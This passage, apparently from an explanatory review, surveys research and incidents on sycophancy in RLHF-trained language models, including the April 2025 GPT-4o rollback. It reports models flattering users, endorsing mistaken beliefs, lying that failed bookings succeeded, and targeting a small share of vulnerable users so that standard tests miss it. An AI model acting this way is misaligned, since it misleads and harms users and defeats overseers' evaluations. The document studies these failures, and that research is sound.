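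This objection applies less to the programming result, because the reward came from running the programs. But the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Nobody has rerun this experiment with both limits removed.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in released products trained on users' feedback.

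### What Anthropic's labellers preferred

Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is another way to win approval without being correct. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. The team fitted a statistical model that used these features to predict the labellers' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

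Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response labellers preferred, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Labellers also favoured truthful responses. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

Optimisation can greatly amplify a small bias like this. A 56% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.24 points. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.24 points higher than every correction. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the ideal policy agrees almost three-quarters of the time. If corrections score 0.24 points higher instead, it agrees only about 2% of the time.

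In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result. For a given prompt, the ideal policy becomes more sycophantic when exp(r/β) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for corrections. Under weak optimisation, this amounts to comparing the average scores. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make the policy more sycophantic even if corrections score better on average. If the reference model almost never agrees with the false claim, training has little agreement to amplify.

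### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested preferences directly, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a response that agreed with the user against one that corrected the user. To make the agreeing response as persuasive as they could, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, preferred the sycophantic response to a correction that gave no explanation 95% of the time. Much of this may reflect a preference for detail. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time.

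Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they were not the users who held the mistaken belief. Using a judge other than the user therefore does not remove the problem when the judge cannot check the facts.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the answers. The objection applies to part of this evidence, because GPT-4 labelled which responses agreed with the user. The crowd workers' choices are more direct evidence, but they show which response people preferred, not whether they saw it as flattery.

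### What optimisation did to each form

Sharma and colleagues measured three forms of sycophancy as optimisation increased. Feedback sycophancy means praising a text more when the user likes it. Answer sycophancy means changing an answer to fit the user's guess. Mimicry means repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet.

Best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model, using up to 32 responses, reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. But feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. In a separate run with a 52-billion-parameter assistant and another reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy increased, while mimicry showed no clear trend.

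Mimicry fell with one optimisation method and rose with the other, although both used the same reward model. The starting policies and prompts also differed, so the method alone may not explain the contrast. Sycophancy was one of several traits that raised the reward model's scores, and training can reduce it by making answers more truthful in other respects.

### Sycophancy before RLHF

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to trace the behaviour through 13 versions of open models. They distinguished two behaviours that earlier studies had often treated as one.

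The first is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model (one with only pretraining) already did this, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger described as unreliable. Later training mostly preserved this ranking of sources.

The second is giving up a correct answer when the user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. The increase began with supervised fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons. In the Tülu 3 family, the supervised fine-tuned version gave up correct answers most often and DPO reduced the tendency, while in OLMo 2 the tendency grew at every stage.

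Labellers' preferences therefore cannot be the only cause of sycophancy, and the effect of training on comparisons depends on how the training is done. The main models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and most were trained with DPO, so the results may not apply to large assistants trained with a separate reward model.

### Correcting the reward

One remedy changes the reward model's input and leaves the labels as they are. Sharma and colleagues prefixed each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-n sampling consistently gave less sycophantic responses when the Claude 2 reward model scored conversations with this prefix than without it.

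In another test, a model told to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge could have found a truthful response for about 75% of the misconceptions, but the ordinary reward model chose one for only about 25%.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false claim. They derive the smallest correction that stops training from making the policy more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the example with a bias of 0.24 points, a penalty of 0.24 would keep agreement at 20%. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the reference model, and applying it requires someone to identify which claims are false.

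### More time or more help for evaluators

Time clearly matters, since the correct answers in the reading task came from people who had no time limit. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit for their evaluators. Their task-specific reward model was trained on judgements made without a time limit, and the policy still became more misleading. This is not a fair test of extra time, because that reward model was not given the passage.

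Another approach is to give evaluators an AI assistant that criticises answers or breaks the task into smaller parts. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such help has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with people who were unlikely to have relevant information that the model lacked. More structured help gave them no overall advantage over just consulting the model.

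Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning and AI behaviour. One assistant used a Sonnet model from Anthropic to offer up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The other used Google's Gemini to divide the question into parts and fill in those it was confident about. The table gives the accuracy of majority-style votes among three people. The last two columns split the questions by whether the same assistant's model had answered correctly on its own.

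| Help | All questions, without → with help | Model wrong, without → with help | Change when model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Divided question (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. As in the worked example, training on their judgements would be risky, because they would more often miss a policy's mistakes if the assistant made the same ones. The comparison was observational, so it doesn't establish that the assistant's help caused the whole difference.

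People who picked from Sonnet's list of answers could not see which one it had ranked first. When the top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, they chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% on a set about values.

On 12.7% of all the questions, people without help were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the correct source would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried using confidence scores to decide whether to trust the person or the model. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each of 260 configurations after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

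## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's detailed account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Ynetnews' *'We messed up': OpenAI panics over GPT-4o’s overly obedient behavior* describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication for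 a spiritual journey, to which ChatGPT responded with pride. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* reports that the model praised the clarity and self-trust of another user, who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. Some of these users were testing the model, so the examples don't establish how often people in distress received such answers.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

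### Several rewards at once

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's policy against a single reward model, but by 2025 it was combining several reward signals for ChatGPT. These measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (the company's written principles for model behaviour), and whether users liked it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

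The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose that a candid answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and that each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.4 points. The reference model flatters 20% of the time, and the KL coefficient is 0.1. The ideal policy then behaves as follows:

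| Changes included | Lead of the candid answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.001% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 0.06% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 3% |
| All three | −0.2 | 65% |

A developer who tested the changes separately would see almost no flattery. Real reward signals may not combine this simply, and OpenAI has not said how it weighted them.

### The release decision

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers tested a handful of candidates this way. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

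Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also tested it by hand, and some said it felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in these tests and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

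None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few experts' negative impressions. It released the model and later called the decision wrong.

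The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate approval. A model trained to get more thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them in a test, whether or not its answers are better.

### What remains uncertain

OpenAI could establish from its own records what happened, what the update contained and where its testing fell short, but it was more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes in the update "may have played a part" and that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported a firmer conclusion, that the company's teams had traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges users liked.

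To test that explanation, OpenAI could train the same model without the ratings reward and keep the other changes. OpenAI describes no such experiment in either of its public accounts. Outsiders also cannot inspect the reward weights, the A/B results or the primary signal, which OpenAI does not identify. It is unclear how new the use of ratings was, because *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from 29 April, describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how the company shapes its models.

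The April changes cannot account for all of the model's sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made it too sycophantic. OpenAI described the late-March version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was sycophantic too. The company did not want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

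The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases do not measure the harm done by the April update, which was in use for only a few days.

### A user's rating and a labeller's comparison

A paid labeller judges every pair in the assigned batch, whereas users choose whether to rate an answer. Suppose 1,000 people receive candid criticism of their work, which satisfies 700 of them and annoys 300. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of the annoyed users click thumbs-down, the developer receives 7 positive ratings and 30 negative ratings. Only 19% of the ratings are positive, although 70% of the users were satisfied.

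Users also usually see only one answer, so a thumbs-up, unlike a comparison, does not show that the answer was better than an alternative. They also have no instructions to put accuracy before friendliness. Neither users nor labellers can always check the facts, but users often ask a chatbot because they do not know the answer. However, users know what they meant by the question, which InstructGPT's labellers usually had to guess. OpenAI also points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

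Users' ratings differ most from paid labellers' when the answer is about the user. Someone who has just described a quarrel rates the reply before finding out whether the advice worked, and may rate it by how it made them feel. Sharma and colleagues found that paid labellers also tend to favour agreement, but labellers have no stake in the quarrel, and flattery aimed at someone else appeals to them less.

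A study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, suggests that what users like can differ from what helps them. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes three experiments in which 2,405 participants read or received sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies about conflicts. In one experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own past over eight rounds. Sycophantic replies made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve the conflict, yet people preferred the models that gave them. The experiments measured intentions, not later behaviour.

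The researchers also made the replies more neutral in tone without changing the content. Co-author Cinoo Lee says in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that this made no difference. A developer who only toned down the compliments could therefore leave the main problem in place.

### Training on simulated users' approval

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains on this kind of feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it with a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, without needing pairs.

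The conversations covered personal problems, risky decisions, political questions and travel bookings that failed because of a technical error. The team told the simulated users to reward some harmful answers, such as support for a self-destructive wish. Within a few rounds, the model learned to give such answers. In the booking task, where users could not see the error, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

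In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the personal conversations rewarded harmful support. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and treated everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss such behaviour too. The GPT-4o update was easier to notice because so many people saw the flattery.

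Paid labelling offers some protection against this targeting, because the model usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its answer. Anthropic's early labellers were an exception, because they held the conversations themselves.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

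These findings depend on how the simulated users behaved. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scenarios are unrealistic, and they did no experiments with real people, partly for ethical reasons. They showed that a model can learn to exploit users who reward harmful answers, even if such users are rare, but not how many real users would reward such answers.

### What OpenAI changed

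After the rollback, OpenAI said problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release and announce even small updates. It also planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily when using their feedback.

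For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI also changed the reward. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with GPT-4o.

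These are OpenAI's own preliminary figures, and they do not include how common sycophancy was initially. The new signal is also a proxy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler sycophancy is a short-term improvement but argues, without measurements, that training against sycophancy could teach a model to hide it better. If the training and test scorers are similar, the published scores could improve while sycophancy that both scorers miss remains.

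Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI's later safety reports also cover related problems. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that a later update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18. A model could improve on both measures and still agree with a user's mistaken belief.

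### Measurements in 2026

The *Science* study also tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. This average combines old and new models, so it does not show whether GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o.

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its assistant Claude for personal guidance. According to figures the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

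Longer arguments produce much higher rates. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who held a mistaken belief, never gave it up and adapted each objection to the tested model's last reply. The test used 100 questions built on false claims and 100 built on stereotypes. A model "collapsed" if it asserted the claim or stereotype as a general truth in its own words.

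| Model | False claims, within 5 → 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 → 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% → 97% | 41% → 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% → 92% | 30% → 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% → 74% | 9% → 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% → 65% | 0% → 20% |

The rates for false claims include 2 to 8 questions per model where the first answer already lacked the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and judged the replies, including its own. A human checker agreed with its verdict on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

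Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic, weakening the model's position 44% of the time, compared with 26% across all tactics. When Gemini and DeepSeek gave in on a false claim, their written reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of the cases examined. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models chose to please the user. That conclusion may be too strong, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

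Few real users argue for 25 turns without giving any ground, so these rates do not estimate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. They also depend heavily on the simulated user. Replacing that user with a fixed script of four objections lowered DeepSeek's collapse rate on false claims within five turns from 50% to 20%.
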